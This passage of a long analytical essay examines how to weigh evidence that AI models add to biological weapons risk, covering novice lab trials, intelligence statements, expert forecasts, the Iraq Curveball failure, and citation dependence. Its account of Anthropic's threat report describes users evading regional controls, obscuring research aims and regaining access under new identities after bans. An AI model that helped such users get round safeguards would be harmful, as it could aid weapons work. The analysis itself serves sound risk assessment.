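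Less than a year and a half after OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift", its executives expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's high-risk class for biological weapons, according to Fortune (2025). This was a forecast, not a repeat of the trial, so it does not show how much a new group of 100 people would have gained.

The baseline is also changing, as people get better at using AI and a control group barred from using it becomes less like the real world. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that anyone can run a human trial for every new model. They suggest running a few large ones, perhaps through a consortium, to find exactly where AI helps people. Researchers could then build simulated tests of those points and run them on each new model. This would be much cheaper, but it would still assume that people keep using the models in the same way.

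### What became of the null results

The 2026 International AI Safety Report gave three reasons for discounting the trials by RAND and OpenAI: small samples, possibly unrepresentative participants and old models. The details of the trials support all three. For example, OpenAI found that its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended. The models' safeguards also hampered both RAND's teams and OpenAI's students, which is a further reason to discount the trials.

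But a good reason to discount a null result is not evidence that AI helps. Hong and colleagues published too late for that edition. A fair summary for the next edition would be that novices with mid-2025 models did no better at completing a difficult laboratory workflow, but that the trial would probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate.

In 2024, RAND reported that the existing generation of models "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack. On 31 December 2025, it published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that current models do raise the risk. The two publications have no authors in common. They also concern different models, so both could be right.

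Brent and McKelvey argue, without running a trial, that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that tacit knowledge protects the public. Their evidence includes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these cases they identify what makes technical projects succeed, and argue that language models can put it into words. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work without a teacher. But making explosives is different from growing viruses, and one success does not show how many others tried and failed.

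Hong and colleagues' results, released seven weeks later, partly support both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a skill traditionally learned from a mentor. This was less surprising than the researchers suggest, because they had assumed 53% when planning the trial. On this task, tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier than many people assume. Almost no one got through the later stages, which looks like support for the traditional view.

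The models also often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, so poor bench skill was not the only cause. Better models could correct these errors of knowledge without anyone becoming more skilled at the bench. Only a repeat of the trial with current models could show how much of the barrier came from such errors.

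## Judging claims that rest on intelligence and company usage records

Volunteers in a trial have agreed to do a harmless task, so a government cannot learn from their results how many people want a biological weapon, who those people are or whether any of them have asked a chatbot for help. In the formula for expected harm that Anterola and colleagues use, trials help to estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the number of attempts must be estimated from other evidence.

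Governments get that information mainly from secret intelligence and from AI companies' records of what their users type. Outsiders can't see either, so they can only read what officials and companies say about these sources and ask how much those statements would support even if they were completely accurate.

### What MI5 has told the public

Ken McCallum's speech of 13 October 2026 is on MI5's website, and *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) links to it. His remarks about people with little skill come from his answers to journalists afterwards, for which readers need press accounts such as LBC's.

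McCallum separated the risk that AI could put dangerous knowledge into the wrong hands, which he called "not yet manifest", from the risk that AI could generate new pathogens. He also made AI's help to unsophisticated attackers conditional on the models' safeguards failing to work as intended. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reduced this to a concern about "terrorists developing bioweapons or even creating new pathogens". In LBC's fuller text, McCallum does not say that terrorists would create the new pathogens.

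The head of MI5 gave his audience little reason to believe him beyond his own record. According to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026), he cited 30 years of assessing threats and said "I'm not easy to alarm". That experience gives his warning some weight, because he has seen many threats come to nothing. But nobody in those 30 years had dealt with an AI-assisted biological attack, so his experience is a better guide to terrorists than to how much an AI model can help them.

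The head of MI5 changed his emphasis in a year. In October 2025 he said that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, and he warned against exaggeration, according to Antena 3's *Șeful MI5 avertizează*, a Romanian report based on CNN's coverage. That report does not mention biology. By 2026, he gave biological weapons more weight than any other misuse of AI. He may have seen new intelligence, or he may have been responding to better models or published warnings. Any of these would justify concern, but only new intelligence would add to what the public already knew.

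McCallum gave no number for the terrorists his officers had caught using AI, though he has given figures for other threats. In the 2026 speech he said that operations connected to Iran had led to more than 50 arrests. Arrests can lead to trials, where defence lawyers test some of the evidence in public. In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), he said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 37 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2017. He also said that year that MI5 would always keep its "methods and techniques confidential". That is a good reason to hide how officers found someone, but a weaker reason to hide how many people they found, unless the number is so small that it would alert those involved.

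The new AI Threat Assessment Centre may eventually give the public more information for judging such claims. It draws on AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to a Politico report relayed in UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*. It is MI5's third such centre, after those for terrorism and for threats from other states. McCallum said it should help agencies avoid giving conflicting assessments, while ministers would still decide what to do.

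AISI brings technical knowledge that intelligence officers lack, but it has no legal power to make companies share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A single agreed assessment is convenient for ministers, but it can hide from everyone else that one agency was much less worried than another.

The terrorism centre already publishes a judgement while keeping the evidence for it secret. It sets the national threat level on a five-level scale, and each level has a published meaning. "Substantial", for example, means that an attack is likely. The public can therefore see when the judgement changes. A similar scale for AI and biological weapons would be more informative than a phrase in an annual speech.

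### What the American agencies have published

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the U.S. intelligence agencies, says its *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* reflects the insights of the entire intelligence community. The assessment's key sentence on biology, that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats", gives no probability or confidence level.

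US intelligence agencies distinguish between likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is how probable they think something is, and their rules tie common phrases to ranges, so "likely" means 55 to 80%. Confidence is how good they think their evidence is. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin of Covid-19 was more likely than a natural one. It leaned towards a laboratory origin but thought its evidence was weak. Many people read "low confidence" as "probably not", which is the opposite of what the CIA concluded.

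"Could" falls outside the scale. In their 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, the agencies explained that they used "might" and "may" when they were unable to assess likelihood, usually because information was missing or fragmentary. It is reasonable to read "could" in the 2026 sentence the same way. The agencies are describing a possibility, and readers cannot tell from the sentence whether they put the chance at 1% or 40%.

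Most public information about classified biological testing of AI models in the United States is about plans. In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden told the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to draw up a roadmap for classified tests of whether models could help create chemical and biological threats. He also asked the Department of Energy for a pilot project with the facilities to run these tests. A month later the government announced a taskforce of the institute and defence, energy, homeland security and health officials. The July 2025 AI Action Plan again gave CAISI the lead in testing advanced models for national security risks, alongside agencies with expertise in biological weapons.

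None of these documents contains a result. The government certainly intended to do classified testing, but the public cannot tell which models the agencies tested, against what baseline or with what outcome. An official's mention of such testing should therefore not add much weight to a claim.

### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Companies have disclosed more about what their users do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from cyber attacks to fraud. Five of the cases concern biology.

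Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) describes three of them in detail:

- In May 2026 an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and better able to evade the immune system. Anthropic linked the request to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians.
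- A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu in mammals.
- Someone used Claude for a grant application from a state-associated laboratory that studies infectious diseases. The work concerned orthopoxviruses, the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

The other two cases were about toxins. Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases and shared its findings with authorities and other AI companies where it thought this was appropriate. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

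Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways the company finds misuse: detection tools, its enforcement team, "intelligence partners" and open sources. The page does not identify the partners. If some are government agencies, a company report can rest partly on government intelligence, and an official who later cites the report may be citing information that came from government in the first place.

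Usage records are good evidence of what people typed. Business Standard's account of the bird flu case, for example, gives the length of the exchange and the kinds of help the researcher asked for, such as data analysis and study design. The records are much weaker evidence of what the work was for. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so the same experiment can be lawful vaccine research in one laboratory and a treaty violation in another. Anthropic acknowledged that such work has legitimate uses. It did not claim that the five users intended harm or that an attack was imminent, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

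Some journalists and commentators went further than Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that researchers used the models "to develop biological weapons". WDBO (2026), an American radio station, kept the conditional and wrote of research that "could have led to" such weapons. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, spoke of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Weber reviewed the report before its release, and he may know things about these countries that he cannot say. But reviewing the report is different from reading the users' messages, and his description assumes an intent to develop weapons, which Anthropic left open.

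A link to a military or state institute is a modest reason for suspicion, because such institutes also do defensive research and public health work. The US Army has an institute for infectious diseases, and the United States kept studying biological weapons for defence after it destroyed its stockpile. Many countries also run their public health laboratories through the state.

The users' concealment looks more damning. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, cites Anthropic's statement that they got round regional controls and tried to "obfuscate the purpose of their research". Hiding the purpose of an experiment is a bad sign, but hiding a location is less so, because Anthropic does not offer Claude everywhere and an ordinary scientist in a blocked country has the same reason to hide theirs.

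How strongly a hidden identity suggests a weapons project depends on how common weapons projects are. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 projects on dangerous viruses use a chatbot and 5 of them serve a weapons programme. If 4 of those 5 hide who they are, and so do 36 of the other 995, only 1 in 10 of the projects that hide is a weapons project. If 50 of the 1,000 were weapons projects and the rates of hiding stayed the same, the share would be more than half. A company can count the users who hide, but it would need intelligence about the country's programmes to know whether 5 or 50 is closer to the truth.

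According to *Anthropic: 'Bad Actors' Abroad Tried Using Claude AI for Bioweapons* (2026), from the conservative news site The Western Journal, Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity by what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science". Some had notable potential for military use, but the figure does not separate them from the rest. Without the note that most were civilian, a reader might suspect every state laboratory using Claude.

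### What outside experts said

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks that chatbots have so far had a "relatively limited" effect on biological risk, according to the Greek site Enikos's summary of a New York Times analysis. He was more worried about models trained directly on genetic data. He approved of Anthropic's monitoring, provided that the company's account, which he could not check, was accurate.

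Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out that nobody knows how many plots have failed, how many the authorities stopped and how many people gave up because the work was too hard. The small number of known biological attacks could therefore mean that few people try or that many try and fail, and AI would matter far more in the second case.

Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic withheld the institutions' names because exposure could jeopardise legitimate research. Publishing the names would have let other biologists look up the institutions' papers and grants and judge for themselves. Withholding them is fair to scientists who may be innocent, and it also suggests that the company was not sure they were guilty.

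Claude's help seems to have been small. Anthropic estimated that Claude gave the bird flu researcher only limited uplift, partly because filters kept the researcher on weaker models. But this is the company's own estimate and concerns old models, and the company wrote that it could not give the same assurance about its current ones. Anthropic also cannot see what these users did with other companies' models or in the laboratory. After the chikungunya case, the operator of the platform that had relayed the request regained access under new identities.

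The five cases do not confirm McCallum's warning. His answers were about attackers with little skill, whereas the people in the three detailed cases were working on research proposals and experiments, and two of them had links to institutions with laboratories. The cases fit better with the American agencies' concern about state programmes, but Anthropic withheld the countries' names, so readers cannot check whether the same states are involved.

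### Checks that need no clearance

Five questions help in judging any claim of this kind. The table applies them to McCallum's remarks on biology, to Anthropic's cases and to a mistaken American intelligence estimate of October 2002 that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological agents.

| Question | MI5, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 | Iraq estimate, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker state a confidence level? | No; "greatest weight" only ranks biology against other misuse | No, as far as intent is concerned | Yes, high confidence |
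| Are facts separate from judgement? | Yes; terrorists have used AI for attack planning, while biology is "not yet realised" | Mostly; messages and dates are facts, and possible weapons use is judgement | No; "Baghdad has mobile facilities" |
| Does the speaker describe the kind of source? | No | Yes; mainly its own users' records | Not to the public |
| Has an oversight committee seen the evidence? | Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can ask for it | No equivalent committee; Anthropic chose what to share | Congress had the classified estimate before it voted on the war |
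| Has anyone declassified it since? | Too early | Names and countries still withheld | Yes, starting with the main judgements in July 2003 |

The Iraq estimate was wrong, even though the agencies stated high confidence in it and members of Congress could read the secret version. Those two checks sound among the most reassuring, but neither exposed the error, because a committee that reads a finished estimate sees the analysts' conclusions and may never learn how few people supplied the evidence for them.

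### The Iraqi mobile laboratories

In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council and cited four human sources. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the next month and found no such laboratories. President George W. Bush appointed an independent commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to investigate the failure. It reported in March 2005 that virtually all the intelligence agencies' information about the laboratories had come from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

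Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed his account to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on it between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let American officers interview him. The commissioners found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not tried to check whether he was telling the truth. The CIA's weapons analysts believed him because his account was detailed and technically plausible. It also matched what they already expected of Iraq, which had hidden a biological weapons programme in the early 1990s.

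An American doctor who met Curveball once, in May 2000, was worried about his reliability. In autumn 2002 a German official warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. Powell did not know about the doctor's concerns or the German warning when he spoke to the Security Council.

Powell's count of four sources was accurate but badly misleading, because the other three added little. One took back his story in October 2003. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his original report, so analysts used it again in the October 2002 estimate.

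Before Curveball's reports came in, the agencies had written that Iraq might have restarted its biological weapons programme, but by October 2002 they wrote that it had biological weapons. A reader comparing the two versions could usefully have asked what new evidence justified the firmer wording, which rested mostly on the reports of this one man in Germany.

After the invasion, American troops found two trailers that the CIA at first presented as mobile laboratories. Inspectors later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen for the Iraqi army's weather balloons. CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and the agency disowned his reports that May. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had invented the story.

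### What changed afterwards

In a December 2004 law, Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence and required that someone be responsible for the quality of the intelligence agencies' analysis. In 2007 the director issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for written analysis. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, express uncertainty and explain its causes, distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternative explanations. A separate directive requires them to cite the reports behind their claims.

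The agencies also changed how they prepare National Intelligence Estimates, their most formal joint judgements. The heads of the agencies that collect intelligence must now assess in writing the strengths and weaknesses of the sources behind the main judgements. If this rule had existed in 2002, an agency head would have had to either vouch for Curveball in writing or state that no American officer had properly interviewed him.

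The UK held its own review under Lord Butler in 2004. The government then created a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis, whose office later issued the standard probability scale that officials used in the 2023 paper on generative AI.

Outsiders cannot easily see whether analysts follow these rules, since most of the work is secret. The rules cover the Annual Threat Assessment, but as American standards they do not apply to a speech by the head of MI5, and no comparable rules apply to a company's report on its users. In such cases the reader has to ask for what the directive would have required.

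### Where the comparison with Iraq fails

The 2002 estimate was about objects that inspectors could look for. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited sites that Curveball had described and found nothing to support his story. McCallum warns of something that he says has not happened, so neither an inspection nor a year without an attack could prove him wrong. This makes his claim harder to test than the one about Iraq.

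McCallum's argument is easier to judge in another respect. Nobody outside the agencies could judge Curveball, but university researchers can test whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory, as Hong and colleagues did. The strength of that part of the argument depends on the published trials, whatever secret intelligence McCallum has. The secret part is about who wants such a weapon and what they have tried.

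The consequences of a mistake also differ. The estimate helped make the case for a war, whereas warnings about AI and biology have so far mainly supported more testing, tighter filters and a new laboratory. These measures cost money and frustrate some scientists, but governments can reasonably accept weaker evidence for them than for an invasion. The standard should be higher if governments use secret evidence to ban a model or to accuse a country of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

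A single source can also be right. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, described a huge secret biological weapons programme whose scale Western agencies had missed. Some American officials were sceptical, but other defectors later supported his account, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed. Unlike the Americans who relied on Curveball, the British questioned their source themselves, and other people could confirm what he said.

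Anthropic is the only source for its five cases, as Germany was for Curveball's claims, and both times everyone else had to work from a summary. But Anthropic's evidence consists of written records, which do not change as a person's account can. An official with permission to read the messages could check the company's account of them far more easily than the Americans could check Curveball's. Anthropic has said publicly that it shared its findings, which leaves open whether any authority has read the messages themselves.

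## Judging expert workshops, committees and forecasts

Intelligence may show who wants a biological weapon, and trials can show whether a chatbot helps a beginner with part of the work. But no study follows an attempt from the first plan to the harm it causes, because running one would mean making a weapon. Officials still have to judge how serious the risk is, so they ask specialists to estimate what the evidence leaves out, including how many people would try to make a weapon and how often someone who succeeds at a harmless laboratory task could also make one.

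They might consult people informally, commission a committee to write a report, or use forecasts, in which each person commits to a number.

### Consultations

MeriTalk reported that Alejandro Mayorkas, then the US secretary of homeland security, named the Department of Energy as a contributor to his department's 2024 report but described the outside contributors only by type, such as private AI laboratories and academia. His description shows that companies contributed to a report about their own products, but not which companies or whether anyone objected to the conclusions. Readers can check the report itself for a list of names and any recorded disagreement.

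Officials can also sound more certain than their documents. The report warned that AI "may" create new risks. In GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Mary Ellen Callahan, whose office wrote the report, said that AI "is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors". An interview like this is evidence of one official's opinion, not of what the contributors agreed.

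In its 2023 paper on generative AI, the UK government credited "expert insights" without naming any experts. *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, lists eight reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the International AI Safety Report. The list omits their employers, and most of them are specialists in AI, not biology. Officials wrote that the reviewers "only provided comments for consideration", so being listed does not mean that a reviewer agreed with the paper.

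The discussion paper has one sentence on expert disagreement about biosecurity, which states that experts differ on the size of the risk. Its footnote cites a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Six of the 16 footnotes in the passage on biology and chemistry cite this report. Officials used it to support both the claim that models can give laboratory instructions and the claim that significant barriers remain. NTI had not yet published the report, so outside readers could not check those footnotes at the time. The government's page still called it "forthcoming" after an update in April 2025.

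Another sentence in the passage begins "Studies have shown", but its footnote cites only the MIT classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, which had no control group. The officials did acknowledge that it was unclear whether AI added anything to a web search, because studies did not yet control for web searches.

Much of the expert opinion in this passage therefore comes from NTI's consultation, not the government's. *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 30 people and lists participants in an appendix. It describes "some disagreement" about the level of risk, but broad agreement that AI would let more people engineer living things and so pose some risk. Because the report gives no count, readers can't tell whether 3 interviewees dissented or 13.

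The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a paper on AI in general, lists 50 people, nearly all with their employers. Seven worked for Google DeepMind. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) also warned in the paper that commercial incentives were "highly likely to influence" what people in the industry said, both publicly and privately. Listing employers lets readers see which of the 50 people that warning might apply to.

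GO-Science thanked its experts for working to "unreasonable deadlines" and acknowledged in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* that the hurry might have left out some evidence or perspectives. In one of the report's five scenarios, terrorist groups try to develop bioweapons with AI tools in 2030. This is not evidence of what the experts expected, because GO-Science wrote that the scenarios were not predictions and that it had deliberately left out largely benign ones.

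### A committee with a published record

The US Department of Defense asked the National Academies how AI-enabled biological tools could affect biosecurity. The National Academies' committee examined three harmful uses: designing molecules such as toxins, making an existing pathogen more virulent, and designing a new virus from scratch. It concluded that the tools could already help design toxins and other relatively simple molecules. It found them much less able to predict what makes a pathogen more harmful, and found none that could design a new virus from scratch.

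The main obstacle was a shortage of data. Good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of one of the report's chapters. The committee saw new datasets as an early sign of what AI would be able to do next.

The committee also recommended an "if-then" approach, in which governments decide in advance what they will do if a particular ability or dataset appears. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) contrasts this with blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. The approach also makes the committee's findings easier to test, because readers know which developments, such as the later AI-composed viruses, are reasons to re-examine them.

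The committee's work is easier to check than an informal consultation because the National Academies publish the members' biographies, public meeting agendas and references. They also name the outside reviewers of each consensus report, who comment on a draft but do not have to endorse the conclusions.

The main drawback of a consensus report is that it contains only wording that all the members could accept. Unless someone publishes a dissent, readers can't tell whether some members were far more worried than others. One member wrote on the website The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people claim, but this does not show how much the other members' views varied.

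### Forecasts with numbers

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) wrote *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. Participants estimated the risk for 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached certain abilities or that governments and companies had introduced certain safeguards.

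| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on SecureBio's virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is only 1.2 percentage points, but for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people it means 1,200 extra expected deaths a year.

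Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. But by April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 had done so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. It is tempting to conclude that the experts now put the risk at 1.5%. To see why they might not, let $q$ be the chance that AI reached this level by early 2026, the date in the question, and $r$ the risk if it did not. A consistent forecaster's overall estimate would be

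$$0.3\% = q \times 1.5\% + (1-q) \times r$$

Since $r$ can't be negative, $q$ can be at most 20%. The 0.3% estimate therefore implies that the forecasters thought AI probably would not reach this level in time. This is only a rough guide, because a group's medians need not be consistent with each other, as one person's estimates should be. When AI did reach this level, the estimate should have risen towards 1.5%, unless the forecasters had overestimated how much the test mattered.

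A later survey suggests that they may have. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 people for the same institute after o3 had matched the virologists. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panel was different, with a larger share of generalists, and some members may not have known about the test result. Still, it would be wrong to quote 1.5% as experts' estimate of today's risk.

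The 0.3% is also not an estimate of the chance of a terrorist attack. In the later survey, "human-caused" included laboratory accidents.

The median also does not show how much the forecasters disagreed, so a summary such as "experts estimate 0.3%" suggests more agreement than there was. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers differed by a factor of up to 200.

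### Scoring the forecasters

If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, nobody will know whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the better estimate, because both mean that an epidemic is very unlikely in any one year. But researchers can score the same people on questions that are answered sooner. For example, Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the results of the novice laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before they were available.

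| Group | Novices who finish with the internet only | Novices who finish with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| 30 generalists, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The generalists' forecasts came closest to the trial's result, and the virologists' were furthest off. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. This matters because consultations and committees usually choose people for their knowledge of the subject. However, this was only one trial with small groups of forecasters, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

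The ranking also depends on what is scored. The virologists expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 1.3, and the generalists expected AI to double it. The trial found no increase, so the virologists were arguably closer on how much AI helps. But the trial could easily have missed a doubling, so it did not prove the generalists wrong.

Forecasters in the first survey underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a written test, while those in the second overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Officials therefore can't correct for expert error by raising or lowering every estimate.

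Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 participants answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. Parry and colleagues interpret the convergence as growing consensus, but the participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

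The panel also estimated what the risk would be if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate was 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would therefore only roughly double the risk, presumably because the forecasters thought an attacker would face other obstacles. Officials need judgement here because no laboratory trial can measure that relationship. The estimate is still only an opinion, but Parry and colleagues can compare it with opinions given after the next trial.

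### What makes a judgement checkable

A reader with no background in biology can check five things. The table compares the British discussion paper, the National Academies' report and the two forecasting studies.

| What to look for | UK government, *Frontier AI* | National Academies | Williams and colleagues; Parry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Eight named reviewers | Named members | Numbers and types of participants |
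| Their interests | No employers beside the names | Biographies, and the study's funders | Fields of expertise and, in the first study, where the institute recruited people |
| What they were asked | Nothing beyond comments on the paper | To assess AI-enabled biological tools | The exact event, its size and the year |
| How far they disagreed | One sentence | One agreed text | Medians and, in the second study, the range of the middle half |
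| Whether anyone can score them | No numerical forecasts on biology | New tools can show that a finding is out of date | Yes, against one trial so far |

Even the forecasts depend on who is chosen to make them. Williams and colleagues recruited some of their experts at AI-biosecurity workshops and from biosecurity think tanks. People who choose that work probably worry about the risk more than other biologists do. GO-Science warned in 2023 that forecasting can suffer from "narrow expertise pools" and works better alongside qualitative evidence.

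### The same people in several roles

Few people know both virology and how to test AI models, so the same names and organisations recur.

- SecureBio devised the virology test that the forecasters were asked about, and it worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to establish that o3 had matched the virologists.
- Emily Soice, lead author of the MIT exercise that the UK government cited, is a co-author of the 2025 forecasting study.
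- Gryphon Scientific wrote and marked the tasks in OpenAI's 2024 trial. A member of its staff had reviewed NTI's report, as had people at Google DeepMind.
- Michael Imperiale, who sat on the National Academies' AI committee, had chaired an earlier one on synthetic biology and biodefence. The National Academies present that committee's 2018 report as a companion to the new one.

The acknowledgements in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, show how closely connected the field is. They include four co-authors of the 2025 forecasting study; Roger Brent, who co-wrote RAND's argument that current models raise the risk; Alex Kleinman, a co-author of the novice trial; and Richard Moulange, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report.

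These links show that people have been in contact, but they don't establish bias or even agreement. The same acknowledgements name Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose book on the barriers to bioweapons stresses tacit knowledge. Brent thinks officials rely on that barrier too much. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave governments with advisers who had never grown a virus or tested a model. But people who build tests have a reason to think their tests matter, and people who work on biosecurity have a reason to think the danger is serious. Governments can keep these specialists and publish their roles beside their names.

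They can also add outsiders with good forecasting records. In the 2025 study, the generalists' estimates were similar to the experts', which is mildly reassuring. But people who have never worked in a laboratory learn about this subject largely from what the same experts write, so their agreement is not fully independent.

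## Counting how many independent sources stand behind a conclusion

When generalist forecasters learned about virology from what the experts wrote, their agreement with the experts adds little evidence. The same is true of documents that take a claim from one another. If an international report, a state government's report and a newspaper all took a warning from one experiment, a minister who reads all three has no more evidence for the warning than after reading one, though it may feel as if three sources agree.

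### Circles, common sources and hardened wording

A citation is circular when the cited claim originally came from the source citing it. Suppose a ministry warns about a model based on a company's system card, and the company's next card cites that warning as evidence. The warning and the new card appear to support each other, but nobody has measured anything new.

A common source is one study or dataset on which several documents depend. Counting it more than once is a mistake, even if the study is excellent. American analysts made this mistake about Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons laboratories, when almost all the reports came from one informant, code-named Curveball.

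A claim becomes stronger when writers drop a qualification as they repeat it. They might change "could" to "can", or turn a company's doubt about one model into a finding about AI in general. Counting sources won't reveal this, because it can happen even when the citations all trace back to a single sound study.

Circular citation should be rare among published documents, because a document can normally cite only what already exists. If a ministry cites a system card, for example, the card came first and cannot cite the ministry. A circle requires a source that changes after publication or is not public when cited, such as a web page that its owner updates, a private briefing, a new edition under an old title or a forthcoming paper (UK officials cited NTI's report as forthcoming in 2023). System cards, company safety frameworks and the International AI Safety Report all come out in successive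 versions, so they are good places to look for circles.

### Drawing the references as a graph

Tracing one claim to its references shows whether the sources support it. To find out how many sources there are, a reader has to trace the claim from several documents at once and put the results in one drawing:

1. Write down one claim, including what someone measured and on which model. "AI makes biological weapons easier to obtain" is too broad, because very different studies bear on it.
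2. Draw a dot for every document that makes the claim, with an arrow to each reference it gives.
3. Follow every arrow until it reaches people who did their own measuring. An arrow that returns to an earlier dot on the same path shows a circle.
4. Mark an arrow as unknown if it ends at a phrase such as "intelligence assessments". It may lead to something new or to a study that is already in the drawing.
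5. Count the measurements, not the documents.
6. Beside each measurement, write its authors, funder, test questions, comparison group and model, and join any two that share one of these.
7. Copy the exact wording beside each dot.

Expert panels are hard to place in this drawing because their conclusions are not measurements, though their members may know things that no study has recorded. If the members had read mostly the studies already in the drawing, their agreement adds only their opinion that those studies are good.

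### What dependence does to the arithmetic

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular model would give beginners serious help towards a weapon. The odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. A report then gives a result that is three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, the reader should multiply the odds by three. Three independent reports of this strength give

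$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 3$$

Three independent reports give odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If all three describe one study, the reader should multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by three only once, which gives 3 to 9, or 25%.

Most real cases fall between these two. Statisticians describe them with an effective number of sources:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

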